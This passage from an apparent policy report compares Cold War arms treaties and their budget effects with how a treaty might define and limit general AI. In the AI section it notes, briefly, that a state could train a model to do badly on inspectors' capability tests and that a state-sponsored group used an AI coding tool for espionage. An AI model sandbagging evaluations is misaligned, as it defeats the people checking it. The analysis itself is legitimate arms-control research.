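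Nixon also claimed that the United States would have spent an extra $15 billion a year on the military if the talks had failed. If he was right, SALT I saved far more than the compensation cost. Van Cleave doubted Nixon's claim, since the agreements hardly changed the Soviet forces Washington expected to face in 1975–77. Nixon also had a reason to choose a high figure, because he was asking Congress to approve the agreements.

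Even if SALT I sped up Trident, it was not a clear case of displacement, because the agreement counted launch tubes on submarines and so limited that class of weapon. Most of the $100 billion promised in 2010 also went to missiles, submarines and bombers that New START counted. The B-1 was a better example of a permitted weapon, because SALT I did not cover bombers. But Carter cancelled it, which shows that a promise to the Chiefs did not bind later presidents.

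Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests is the clearest case of spending caused by a treaty, since the United States would not have needed to do so if those tests had remained legal. But it was preparation for a restricted activity, so it isn't displacement either. Better detection of foreign tests was also partly a response to the treaty, and it produced no weapons. The cruise missile is the most convincing case of a compensation deal that helped create a permitted weapon, though the bargaining motive described earlier probably mattered as much as the Chiefs' request.

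### Does modernisation help to win agreements?

Officials have long argued that new weapons also persuade the other side to sign. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy, warned that cutting American nuclear programmes during negotiations would give the initiative to Moscow or Beijing. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, checks this argument against four treaties and finds that its supporters usually start from a successful agreement and then look for spending that came before it.

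The ABM Treaty followed American funding for the Safeguard missile defence, which was unrelated to the test-ban safeguards. But American support for Safeguard was weak, and in 1969 it survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. Soviet leaders probably knew this, and may themselves have doubted that missile defences were worth the cost. Woolf accepts that she can't rule out that Safeguard helped bring about the treaty, since nobody can rerun the negotiations without it.

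The INF Treaty is a better case for modernisation. In 1979, NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. Its members thought Moscow was unlikely to give up its SS-20s unless it faced a similar threat. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in response to the first deployments in 1983. It returned in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and he wanted to reduce the burden of military spending. Woolf concludes that the change of leadership mattered at least as much as the missiles. Her argument shows that the missiles were not enough on their own, but Gorbachev might still have refused to give up the SS-20s without getting something in return.

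START, signed in 1991, limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. The talks made no progress while American defence budgets were rising fastest, although Reagan's supporters credit his military build-up for the treaty. Negotiations took nine years, partly because the two sides had to agree on how to count the new American weapons. The ABM Treaty had taken about four years and the INF Treaty about five. The MX missile was of little use as a bargaining chip. A presidential commission recommended in 1983 that the United States deploy it, partly to win cuts in heavy Soviet missiles, but Woolf finds no evidence that Reagan planned to trade it away, and START did not stop it.

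In START II, signed in 1993, the United States agreed to give up the MX in exchange for the elimination of Russia's heavy missiles. By then the Pentagon had lost interest in the MX and Russia was short of money. Woolf regards this as a clear case of successful bargaining from strength, but START II never entered into force. Russia abandoned it in 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty, then kept its heavy missiles and began developing replacements.

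Woolf asks whether new weapons win concessions from a rival. The evidence that compensation wins Senate votes is somewhat better. Dirksen changed his position in 1963 after receiving Kennedy's assurances. The large majorities for SALT I make it hard to tell whether that deal was necessary, although the vote might have been closer if the Chiefs had testified against it. The 1999 defeat shows that even a generous package, with endorsements from four former chairmen, can fail.

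### Who could demand a price for an AI treaty?

No government has yet negotiated a treaty that restricts general AI, so any answer is inference. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs would probably have much the same influence over senators as before, and the heads of intelligence agencies might too if their work had come to depend on general AI. Just as Clinton relied on the laboratory directors, a president would need experts to say whether narrow systems could do the military's work, and many of them would be employed by AI companies or defence contractors with money at stake. All of these groups could ask for funding for permitted military AI, some of which would already be in the budget. A president could avoid the two-thirds vote with an executive agreement, but Nixon did that with the Interim Agreement and still sought the Chiefs' support. Much less is known about Beijing. The Communist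 Party controls the armed forces, and the legislature does not openly contest treaties, so any bargaining would probably be private. China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996 and has not ratified it, but outsiders have no record like Moorer's diary to show whether its generals objected or what they wanted in return.

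## Did arms control cut military spending or only move it?

A treaty can affect spending on the weapon it limits, on the wider category of weapons, and on defence as a whole, and these don't have to rise or fall together. A navy that stops building battleships saves the full cost of those ships, but it saves less on warships overall if it builds cruisers instead, and taxpayers may save nothing if the army gets the remaining money. Total spending could fall, stay the same as money moves to other weapons, or rise.

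Deep cuts in a weapon can also save surprisingly little money. In testimony to the Senate, Reischauer (1991), who directed the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimated that cutting American long-range warheads from 12,900 to 1,000 and abolishing all shorter-range ones would reduce the yearly cost of nuclear forces by only about a third. Cleaning up nuclear waste would cost the same however many warheads remained, and a larger share of the remaining launchers would be expensive mobile ones.

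The totals also depend on what an analyst counts as strategic spending. The Department of Defense's budget compendium, the *FY25 Green Book*, gives $33 billion for strategic forces in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) expected American nuclear forces to cost about $95 billion a year over the following decade. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted weapons laboratories, early-warning systems and likely overruns.

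### The slump of 1921

Governments badly wanted to spend less when they signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922. British GDP fell by 9.7 percent in 1921, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, and even conservative newspapers that usually supported the navy demanded deep cuts in its budget. Japan's naval budget had grown nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, but the defence analyst Costlow notes that the downturn threatened the building plans of all three leading naval powers. In the United States, Congress overwhelmingly adopted Senator William Borah's resolution calling for a naval conference, with the stated aim of lowering spending.

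The wish to save money therefore helped produce the treaty, and would probably have led to some savings without it. The United States, Britain and Japan all saved money after signing, but their savings soon shrank as they developed more advanced ships. The Pentagon's inflation-adjusted series for categories of forces starts only in 1962, so it doesn't include comparable figures for these changes.

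The treaty cut spending on battleships. It also seems to have cut total naval spending at first, before governments moved part of the savings to other parts of their navies. The shrinking savings don't show that the treaty raised spending, because nobody knows how many of the cancelled battleships the governments, which were short of money, would have finished.

### The American budget around four later treaties

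The figures below, from the Department of Defense, are in billions of 2025 dollars. They count the money the Pentagon could commit in each fiscal year. The last column gives the change in strategic forces over an equally long period before each agreement.

| Agreement and years compared | Strategic forces | All defence | Strategic forces, equal period before |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972–76 | 53 to 37 (−31%) | 581 to 512 (−12%) | −22% |
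| SALT II, 1979–84 | 35 to 71 (+104%) | 534 to 739 (+39%) | −17% |
| INF, 1987–91 | 57 to 41 (−27%) | 752 to 712 (−5%) | +2% |
| START, 1991–97 | 41 to 13 (−69%) | 712 to 523 (−27%) | −40% |

The "strategic forces" category includes bombers as well as missiles. The series has no separate line for the launchers that SALT I froze or the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, so it can't show how spending on those weapons changed.

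Spending on strategic forces fell by almost a third in the four years after the 1972 SALT I agreement. But it had already halved between 1962 and 1967, before the talks began, as the United States completed its first big missile build-up. Whether the agreement seems to have sped up the decline depends on the starting year. Spending fell by 6 percent a year from 1968 to 1972 and by 9 percent a year afterwards. If the count starts in 1969, however, the decline before the agreement was more than 10 percent a year, so it slowed after 1972.

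The Vietnam War explains much more of the fall in total defence spending. Between 1968 and 1976 the total fell by $220 billion. General-purpose forces, which include most troops, ships and tactical aircraft, accounted for nearly half of the fall, and strategic forces for only a seventh. Military budgets often shrink after wars even without arms control. In *Summary of the Economic Effects of Reduced Defense Spending*, Glass (1990) calculates that the American defence budget fell by 6 percent a year in real terms from 1968 to 1973, and by 23 percent a year from 1952 to 1954, after the Korean War.

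The effect of détente, the easing of superpower tension in the early 1970s, is harder to separate from the effect of SALT. A government that feels less threatened may both sign a treaty and spend less, even if the treaty itself saves nothing. But SALT was also part of détente, so subtracting the whole effect of détente would remove some of the treaty's own effect.

If SALT I moved money into new technology, research spending should have risen. The Pentagon's research programme did grow, from $35 billion in 1971 to $41 billion in 1973, and then stayed at about $40 billion while strategic forces continued to shrink. But most of the rise came in fiscal 1972, which ended five weeks after Nixon signed the agreement. Another table in the same volume shows what the Pentagon paid out for all research, development and testing, including work on weapons already approved for service. By that measure,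 spending fell from $51 billion in 1972 to $43 billion in 1976.

The SALT I figures therefore best fit a modest reallocation within a shrinking budget. Brito and Intriligator's model predicted that total spending would be higher with a treaty than without one. The figures show no sign of this, but they don't refute it, because the budget might have fallen further without the treaty.

Strategic spending doubled in the five years after SALT II, even though the United States kept within the treaty's launcher limits. The treaty did not limit spending, and other events better explain the increase. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing, and Reagan won the 1980 election promising to rebuild American military power. Spending on general-purpose forces also rose, by 41 percent. Without SALT II, nuclear spending might have risen even faster.

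### Missiles and troops in Europe

The INF Treaty probably produced a real cut in spending, but a very small one. It removed shorter-range "theatre" missiles, which cost much less than long-range forces. By 1991, when the INF missiles had gone, the remaining theatre nuclear forces cost about $1.6 billion a year to buy and operate, by Reischauer's figures, out of almost $50 billion for all nuclear forces. The treaty also added the expense of verification, which was costing the United States roughly $150 million a year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary Effects of the President's Conventional Arms Proposal* (1989).

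That paper was mainly about troops and tanks. In 1989 President Bush proposed limits on conventional forces in Europe that would have required the United States to withdraw and demobilise about 30,000 troops. The office estimated that this would save about $2 billion a year in pay and running costs, in 1990 dollars. Tanks and aircraft brought home from Europe would replace older ones, saving another $6 billion in purchases over many years.

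These estimates assumed that no other policy changed. The limits applied only between the Atlantic and the Urals, so the United States could have enlarged its reserves at home, or bought more ships and aircraft to carry forces back to Europe in a war. The office warned that such decisions could cancel the savings or add to the budget.

The office thought savings could also be far larger than those from the withdrawal itself if Washington concluded that it faced less danger and cut forces the agreement did not cover. The Warsaw Pact would have had to destroy almost 32,000 tanks, and NATO about 2,000. Governments signed a treaty on conventional forces in November 1990, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved the following year, so we can't tell from later budgets which estimate was right.

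### How much did START save?

The Congressional Budget Office published its first estimate, *Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty*, in February 1990, during the negotiations. The paper assumed that Moscow would accept the American proposals on every open question. It left out sea-launched cruise missiles, which the talks did not cover, and the cost of verification. Reischauer gave two more estimates in September 1991, after the signing.

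| Published | What the United States was assumed to buy | Compared with | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | All planned weapons, including 132 B-2 bombers | Spending in 1990 | $3 billion |
| 1990 | A cheaper mix, including 66 B-2s | Spending in 1990 | $8 billion |
| 1990 | Nothing beyond weapons already ordered, including 15 B-2s | Spending in 1990 | $12 billion |
| 1991 | The current plan, with 75 B-2s, adjusted to comply with START | The plan of January 1990 | Nearly $7 billion |
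| 1991 | The same | The current plan | At most a few hundred million dollars |

(The 1990 estimates are in 1990 dollars and the others in 1992 dollars.)

The savings in the first three rows vary fourfold under the same treaty. START limited how many warheads each side could deploy, but mostly left governments free to choose which weapons carried them. The United States could comply by retiring old missiles while buying every new one it wanted, which might even raise costs for a few years. Most of the difference between $3 billion and $12 billion therefore comes from a decision about modernisation that Congress could have made without a treaty.

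The last two rows differ only in what the analysts compared START with. By 1991 the administration had already planned most of the reductions the treaty required, so the treaty seemed to save almost nothing. Reischauer suggested that progress in the talks may have allowed those earlier reductions, in which case comparison with the January 1990 plan would be fairer. But he added that federal budget pressure could also explain some of them. The lower figure leaves out savings made in anticipation of the treaty, and the higher one probably includes unrelated cuts.

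Between 1991 and 1997, yearly spending on strategic forces fell by $29 billion in 2025 dollars, far more than either figure. Reischauer's higher estimate is about $16 billion in the same dollars, so even if START produced all of those savings, it would account for only a little over half of the fall. The timing also points to other causes. Three-quarters of the fall had happened by fiscal 1994, which ended before START entered into force that December. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and a month later Bush stopped the B-2 programme at 20 aircraft and cancelled a new small missile, although START required neither decision. START supports the view that arms control cut spending rather than moving it, but most of the savings came from the end of the Cold War.

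The choice of spending series can also create a false effect. American defence outlays, the money paid out, fell by 13 percent in fiscal 1991, the year START was signed, and rose by 5 percent the next year. Almost the whole drop comes from receipts, which are subtracted from outlays and that year included allied governments' payments towards the Gulf War.

### What would the United States have spent without limits?

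In June 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe SALT II, and Congress asked what this might cost. Dombey (1986), in *Forgoing SALT*, started from a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union could have 21,000 long-range warheads by the mid-1990s without arms control, up from about 10,000. Matching that number would have taken 867 more MX missiles in existing silos, for about $27 billion in 1987 dollars, or 36 more Trident submarines, for about $94 billion. Over ten years, buying the submarines would have added 38 percent to the Pentagon's yearly spending on strategic forces, not counting crews and new bases.

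Dombey meant these figures as an illustration of what could happen, not a forecast. The administration expected neither side to change its plans much, partly because the Soviet economy was weak. She also found that the United States might not need to match a Soviet build-up at all. After a Soviet attack that came with some warning, it would still have about 9,800 warheads, compared with 9,300 if both sides had kept to the limits. The United States could have kept the higher number by retaining older submarines and fitting more bombers with cruise missiles, at a cost of only about $1.1 billion over the first few years. (This also assumed some extra spending to protect bombers and small missiles.)

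The limits also allowed arsenals to grow considerably. Dombey expected American warheads to increase from 10,500 to 13,700 by 1996 even if the SALT limits stayed in force. SALT II therefore saved only what the two sides would have spent on weapons beyond the limits, which could have been close to zero.

The United States exceeded the SALT II limits in November 1986, and no great build-up followed. Dombey had considered a large expansion that would give the Soviet Union 14,300 warheads by 1990, but the Congressional Budget Office counted about 11,000 in February 1990. American spending on strategic forces fell by 31 percent between 1986 and 1990, more likely because Reagan's largest purchases were ending and relations with Moscow were improving than because the United States had abandoned SALT II. A fall in spending after a treaty is therefore not enough to show that the treaty caused it.

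New START raised the same question decades later. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) estimated how much more the Pentagon might spend if that treaty expired. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that the extra cost ranged from nothing, if the United States kept its existing plans, to $439 billion plus $28 billion a year for maintenance, if it returned to START levels by the most expensive route. The Arms Control Association's *CBO Report Strengthens Case for New START Extension* explains that the cheaper route was to put more warheads on existing missiles and bombers.

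Now that New START has expired, analysts will soon be able to compare spending before and after its limits ended. They should measure new spending against the Pentagon's 2024 plan rather than the 2025 budget, because that plan, made while the treaty was in force, already had spending on strategic forces rising by 38 percent after inflation between 2025 and 2028. Only spending above the planned level would suggest that losing the treaty made a difference, though China's growing arsenal could also be the reason.

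### The missing Soviet figures

All these series are American, and nothing comparable exists for the Soviet Union. For decades Moscow published a single defence figure that left out most of the cost. In 1989 Gorbachev said the true budget was 77 billion roubles, almost four times the figure previously announced, and many Western analysts thought even this was too low. Soviet prices didn't reflect real costs either, because the state set them.

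The CIA tried to get around this by counting Soviet weapons and troops and estimating what each would cost. The results depended heavily on the assumed prices. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in roubles without finding more troops or weapons. That error is much larger than any plausible effect of SALT I on spending. Dombey did not try to estimate what a Soviet build-up would cost Moscow.

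In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since the mid-1970s. SALT may have contributed to this, but so may the slowing Soviet economy, which also gave Soviet leaders a reason to want treaties. The most plausible reading is still that the Soviet Union responded to SALT I by shifting resources from new silos to better missiles. The evidence for this is what the Soviet Union built, because the spending figures can't confirm it.

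## How do treaties decide what falls inside the limit?

An arms limit can shift effort only to weapons it doesn't cover, and the treaty's definitions determine which weapons those are. Some weapons are easy to classify, but others can do several jobs, and a small change to the wording or to the weapon determines whether the limit covers them. The SALT II negotiators spent years on three hard cases, which were a Soviet bomber, cruise missiles, and Soviet ballistic missiles that the United States considered too large. A restriction on general AI would raise similar disputes about systems that satellites can't photograph.

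### The Backfire bomber

The Tupolev Tu-22M, which NATO called Backfire, was a Soviet bomber that entered service in the mid-1970s. It would count towards the SALT II limit on missile launchers and bombers only if it was classed as a "heavy" bomber. The Soviet Union could build as many medium bombers as it liked. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) follows the dispute over how to class it from 1973 until after the signing in 1979.

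The answer depended largely on range, which varies with how a bomber is flown. An aircraft flies furthest at high altitude and below the speed of sound. It burns much more fuel if it flies low to avoid radar or goes supersonic. By published estimates, a Backfire that stayed high could fly more than 2,500 nautical miles (4,600 kilometres), drop its bombs and return without refuelling. It could go about twice as far one way. American studies concluded that it could only just reach the United States on a one-way flight at high altitude and land in a third country.

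Refuelling in the air would have extended that range. The Backfire had a refuelling probe, although the Soviet Union had few tankers. American negotiators first used range estimates that assumed no refuelling, because their own bombers relied heavily on tankers and Washington wanted to keep tankers out of the talks.

American agencies disagreed about whether to count the Backfire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count it because it could reach the United States, whatever its usual job. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that the Soviet Union was dividing its Backfires about equally between the navy and its long-range air force, and was assigning them to targets in Europe and at sea. The CIA estimated a much shorter range for the bomber than the Defense Intelligence Agency did. Pentagon officials working on SALT called the Backfire "the world's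 best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber". The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* argued that the plane's strategic importance went beyond the problem of agreeing on a definition.

Moscow said the Backfire was a medium bomber, and Brezhnev treated this as a matter of personal honour. The Soviet Union also already had to scrap 200 to 250 launchers or bombers under the treaty, and would have had to give up one more for every Backfire that counted. Washington had a reason not to insist, because the Soviet Union would have demanded in return that the United States count its nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe, many of which could reach Soviet territory.

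Henry Kissinger told reporters after the Vladivostok summit of 1974 that neither the Backfire nor the American FB-111 would count toward the limit. When senators objected, he let the delegation try to include the Backfire anyway. In January 1976 he offered to exempt the 120 already built if later ones counted, then to leave up to 275 outside the limit until 1982. The Soviet Union refused both offers. A Ford administration draft, *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, would have left the Backfire unlimited "for time being" and promised more talks, but the Soviet Union rejected postponement too.

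Under President Carter, American officials drew up a list of twelve assurances they wanted from Moscow about the Backfire. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance reportedly found the list so ridiculous that he left it to a deputy, and the final version was much shorter. On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a statement that the Backfire was a medium bomber and that the Soviet Union did not intend to give it intercontinental capability, by refuelling or otherwise. The statement also promised not to increase the aircraft's radius of action enough to reach American territory, or to raise the rate of production. Carter asked whether the current rate was 30 a year. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko refused to answer, and they argued until the next day, when Brezhnev confirmed the figure. The Backfire did not count toward the limit, and the United States kept the right to build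 a similar aircraft.

American critics attacked nearly every part of the Soviet assurances about the Backfire bomber. Radius means the distance an aircraft can fly and still return, so the promise about the bomber's radius did not cover one-way missions. A draft report from the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that Moscow had promised not to give the Backfire an ability it already had. A House panel thought the assurances worthless because they would restrain the bomber in peacetime but not in a war. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee wanted ratification to depend on explicit Soviet agreement that the statement was binding. Croker quotes the remark that "a bad Backfire kills Americans, a good Backfire kills Europeans", which reflects a separate European complaint that a bomber unable to reach America could still reach Europe.

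The exclusion covered a large number of bombers. The Senate draft forecast 375 to 400 Backfires in all, compared with a treaty ceiling of 2,250 launchers and bombers. But it also said that the programme would continue much as it would have without an agreement. This counts against displacement, and there is little sign that the exclusion led the Soviet Union to build more bombers.

### Cruise missiles and their carriers

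Cruise missiles, which the United States had revived in 1972, were harder still to define. The Vladivostok accord covered bomber-launched missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The Soviet Union took this to include cruise missiles, while the United States said it meant only ballistic ones. Huisken finds the Soviet reading more convincing, because the two sides had discussed air-launched cruise missiles at the summit and the United States was not developing any long-range ballistic missile for bombers.

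The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) classed any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres as a heavy bomber, however far the aircraft could fly. A Soviet Backfire bomber equipped with such missiles would therefore have counted toward the limit.

Nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at it, so the negotiators added rules, which Huisken reprints. They defined range as the distance a missile could fly before it ran out of fuel, measured along the ground. Once a missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of its type counted as long-range. Shorter-range types had to look different from long-range ones, as did unarmed drones from cruise missiles, and neither side could convert drones into cruise missiles or cruise missiles into drones.

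Nuclear and conventional cruise missiles could look the same. In late 1978 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, worried that the Soviet Union might put nuclear cruise missiles on its Backfire bombers and claim they were conventional. Carter had earlier wanted to exempt conventional cruise missiles, but he therefore agreed to limit them as well.

The treaty also required visible differences between aircraft that could do a heavy bomber's job and similar ones that could not. For example, the Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers of a heavy-bomber type. It would have had to alter them within six months of the treaty's entry into force, so that satellites could confirm they could no longer serve as bombers. The Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter related to the Tupolev-95 bomber, stayed outside the limit in its existing form.

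One counting rule probably affected what the superpowers built. Each side could have a combined total of 1,320 launchers for missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, but no more than 1,200 of these could be for ballistic missiles. A country that used all 1,200 could fill the other 120 places only with bombers. At the permitted average of 28 cruise missiles per bomber, these could carry 3,360. Huisken thinks the rule virtually guaranteed that the Soviet Union would modernise its bombers, although Kissinger had predicted after Vladivostok, before the rule was proposed, that it would probably give them up altogether. But the negotiators did not propose the rule until September 1977, when the Soviet Union had probably already committed itself to new cruise missiles, so the rule may have enlarged the Soviet programme but probably did not start it.

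### What made a missile heavy?

SALT I barred both sides from replacing light intercontinental missiles with heavy ones, but the Soviet Union refused to define "heavy". The Americans responded by declaring unilaterally that they would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service. They later put the greatest permissible increase at about 32 percent.

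That figure probably came from the agreed limit on silos, whose dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. The two sides had not specified whether this applied to width, depth or volume. If a silo becomes 15 percent wider, its volume increases by 32 percent (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32). If it also becomes 15 percent deeper, the increase is 52 percent. The new Soviet SS-19 had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, 45 percent more than the 69 cubic metres of the SS-11 it was to replace. The SS-19 broke the American rule, but Moscow had never accepted it, and Washington did not call the missile a violation.

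The dispute mattered because a bigger missile can carry more or larger warheads, and SS-11s made up about 60 percent of the Soviet intercontinental force. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to limit throw-weight, the payload a missile can lift. According to the OSD Historical Office, he thought equal numbers of launchers or warheads would not protect American missiles if Soviet ones could lift much more. Kissinger preferred to count launchers and warheads, partly because those limits were easier to negotiate. Each government favoured a measure that didn't restrict its own strengths, and Soviet officials objected that a limit on missile throw-weight would not count the heavy loads American bombers could carry.

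SALT II finally defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light missile in service when the treaty was signed. That missile was the SS-19, so the weapon that had angered the Americans set the upper limit for light missiles. The treaty also limited any increase in a silo's volume to 32 percent.

These disputes produced several techniques that a treaty on AI could borrow, each with its own weakness.

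| Technique | Example in SALT II | How a state could gain while staying legal |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | 600 km for cruise missiles | Build just below the number |
| Visible design difference | Altered Soviet tankers | Improve parts that satellites cannot see |
| Counting rule | A launcher type tested with MIRVs always counts as having them | Put more warheads on each launcher that counts, up to the number tested |
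| Side statement | The Backfire assurances | Exploit vague words, or reject the other side's reading |

### Four ways to define general AI

Current proposals mostly rely on training compute, supported by other tests. A limit on training compute is the closest equivalent to the 600-kilometre rule. An inspector could estimate the compute used from the number of chips at a site, their speed and how long they ran, and check the estimate against electricity use and the developer's records.

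A state could still get more capability out of each operation. Suppose better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year. After four years, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could do what had once taken 1.6 × 10^25, close to the figure for GPT-4. A state could also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, says that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly did this with Western models. Or a ministry could train ten specialist models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and write software to send every question to the right one. Each model would be under a ceiling of 10^24, although together they would have used nine times that amount.

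A treaty could instead measure capability. Inspectors would test a model in many fields, and it would count as general if it did well in enough of them. This is closer to what the treaty is meant to prevent, but it has the same problem as measuring the Backfire's range. A model may fail a test on its own and pass when it has search tools, more time, or software that lets it check its work. A state could show inspectors the bare model and add the tools later, much as an air force could add tankers. It could also cheat by training the model to do badly on the tests. Testing a finished model also happens only after the developer already has it. Intelligence agencies would also object because the results would show rivals what their software could do.

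A limit based on intended use would be the easiest to write but probably the hardest to check. Inspectors could read contracts, interview users and, with permission, examine records of what people asked the system to do, but they could not inspect plans for a future war. American officers who wanted to count the Backfire bomber made the same point when they argued that treaties should rest on what a weapon can do. Users can also turn software to a new purpose without visibly changing it. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign against about thirty targets. Under a limit based on intended use, a ministry could keep a very capable general model legal by declaring a narrow purpose for it.

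Under the fourth approach, a treaty would list approved methods and ban everything else. For example, it might allow developers to train an image recogniser on labelled photographs but not a model on text about every subject. Inspectors would compare the training code, the data and any starting model with the list. This could work well for familiar kinds of narrow AI, if defence ministries agreed to show their code. But lists go out of date. SALT II named four types of heavy bomber and left it to a joint commission to agree on criteria for future ones. An AI list would need revising much more often, and a rival could delay each revision. A state could also enlarge an approved method, or combine several, until the result did things the drafters had not expected.

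### Three military systems

Suppose the treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP. A defence ministry trains a target-recognition model from scratch with 10^21 FLOP. It uses another 10^22 to adapt an old general model, originally trained with 10^25, into an assistant for intelligence analysts. It also trains a cyber agent, a program that finds and exploits security flaws by itself, with 9 × 10^23. The entries below are inferences about how each line would treat these three systems.

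| Where the treaty draws the line | Target recogniser | Intelligence assistant | Cyber agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Legal | Legal if only new training counts | Legal |
| Measured capability | Legal | Illegal unless old models are exempt | Depends on how broad its skills are |
| Intended use | Legal unless the treaty bars weapons | Legal if analysis is a permitted use | Legal if declared for permitted security work |
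| Approved methods | Legal if image training is on the list | Illegal unless the list allows general starting models | Depends on whether the list allows training agents by trial and error |

Target recognisers are legal almost everywhere, so money could move into them however a treaty defined general AI. Only a separate rule on weapons would stop this, and even that would be awkward to apply, because a model that finds warships in satellite images could also find fishing boats in distress.

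The assistant is legal if a limit on computation counts only new training, as the limit in the MIRI draft does. The ministry could restrict the assistant to questions about intelligence, but the underlying model would keep most of its other abilities, and further training might make them usable again. The restriction can't be made visible from outside, the way a tanker can be altered so that the change shows up in satellite images. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the original model's file, but any further training would change the file and its fingerprint.

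A better solution would copy the SALT II rule on MIRVs, which counted every launcher of a type tested with several warheads as carrying several. An AI treaty could presume that any model descended from a general one is general. This would close the gap but also ban harmless civilian tools derived from general models, unless their owners could get exemptions. Developers would have to record where each model came from, and a ministry with a secret copy of an old model could falsify those records.

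The cyber agent is the hardest of the three to classify. To break into a network, it must read technical documents, write programs and plan many steps, so it may be good at other work too. If inspectors test only for breadth, it might pass as narrow AI because it can't answer questions about law or medicine. If they also test for hacking, they could catch it, but the treaty would then restrict a dangerous narrow system as well as general AI. A limit on training also would not restrict how many copies the ministry ran, and hundreds of permitted agents working at once could do far more damage than one.

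It is unclear how good such an agent could become below the ceiling. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's April 2026 disclosure that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Mythos is a general model, so its success does not show that a small specialist could match it. A specialist trained on examples from a general model might come closer than one trained from scratch.

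A treaty would do better to combine these lines instead of choosing one. Large amounts of computation could trigger an inspection, and inspectors could then test the model and trace its origins. SALT II similarly combined flight tests, visible features and numerical limits. Small military models would still fall outside the limit unless the treaty also addressed them directly.

### Can anyone count AI?

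Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole approach. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon that states can count and cap. In their view it is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over what goes into it: chips, factories, electricity and skilled people. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft fraudulent emails at noon and help design proteins in the evening, while nothing an inspector could count has changed. They say that neither computing time nor trained models nor engineering talent lends itself to inspections or ceilings. (According to a note at the end of the article, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of the authors, and the authors edited it.)

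Their argument is convincing about use. If an army may keep a general model, counting chips will not reveal whether the army is using it to translate documents or to plan an attack. The argument is much weaker about production, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects. They themselves want strict American export controls on chips and on cloud access to them, which would make little sense if nobody could track chips at all.

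Dodge and Hochberg reply that existing controls have gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over the alleged misrepresentation of where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. A Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities looking for cloud access to restricted chips. These cases show that smuggling and rental are problems, but they arose under a system in which one country tries to deny chips to another. Under a treaty, inspectors could visit declared sites in both countries and compare what they found with manufacturers' sales records. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat anyway, and chips sold before the treaty would be hard to trace.

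Counting chips also sets only an upper bound on training compute. A thousand H100s could perform at most about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, enough for thirty training runs at the 10^24 ceiling, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Even a single H100 could train the 10^21 FLOP target recogniser in less than two weeks.

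## What do states now spend on military AI, and how much of it is narrow?

No government publishes what it spends on narrow military AI, so there is no ready baseline for measuring whether restrictions on general AI would shift spending to it. The United States comes closest because the Pentagon publishes detailed budget requests, but its headline totals for drones and AI include aircraft, shipping containers and data centres as well as software.

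Military AI spending goes to narrow AI, general models and hardware. Armed forces can use general models to summarise reports, write code or draft plans, and spending on these models includes the computers bought to run them. The hardware consists of airframes, boats, engines and batteries that are labelled "autonomous" in budgets but would cost much the same if a person steered them.

Governments don't report spending on narrow AI separately because they budget by programme. The price of a drone covers its airframe, radio and software, and perhaps only the manufacturer knows the software's share. One cluster of chips can run both a target recogniser and a general assistant. Budget categories are also broad. The Pentagon's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives a single total for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", which includes both drones flown by joystick and drones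 that navigate themselves. Some details are secret too. The request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", and the only public explanation is that the money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities".

### Drones in the American request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. About $1.1 trillion would come through the annual spending bills. The other $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority.

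The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in fiscal 2027, about 240 times the $225.9 million the office received in 2026. DAWG was created in 2025 to take over Replicator, the Biden administration's programme to buy thousands of cheap, expendable drones. Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

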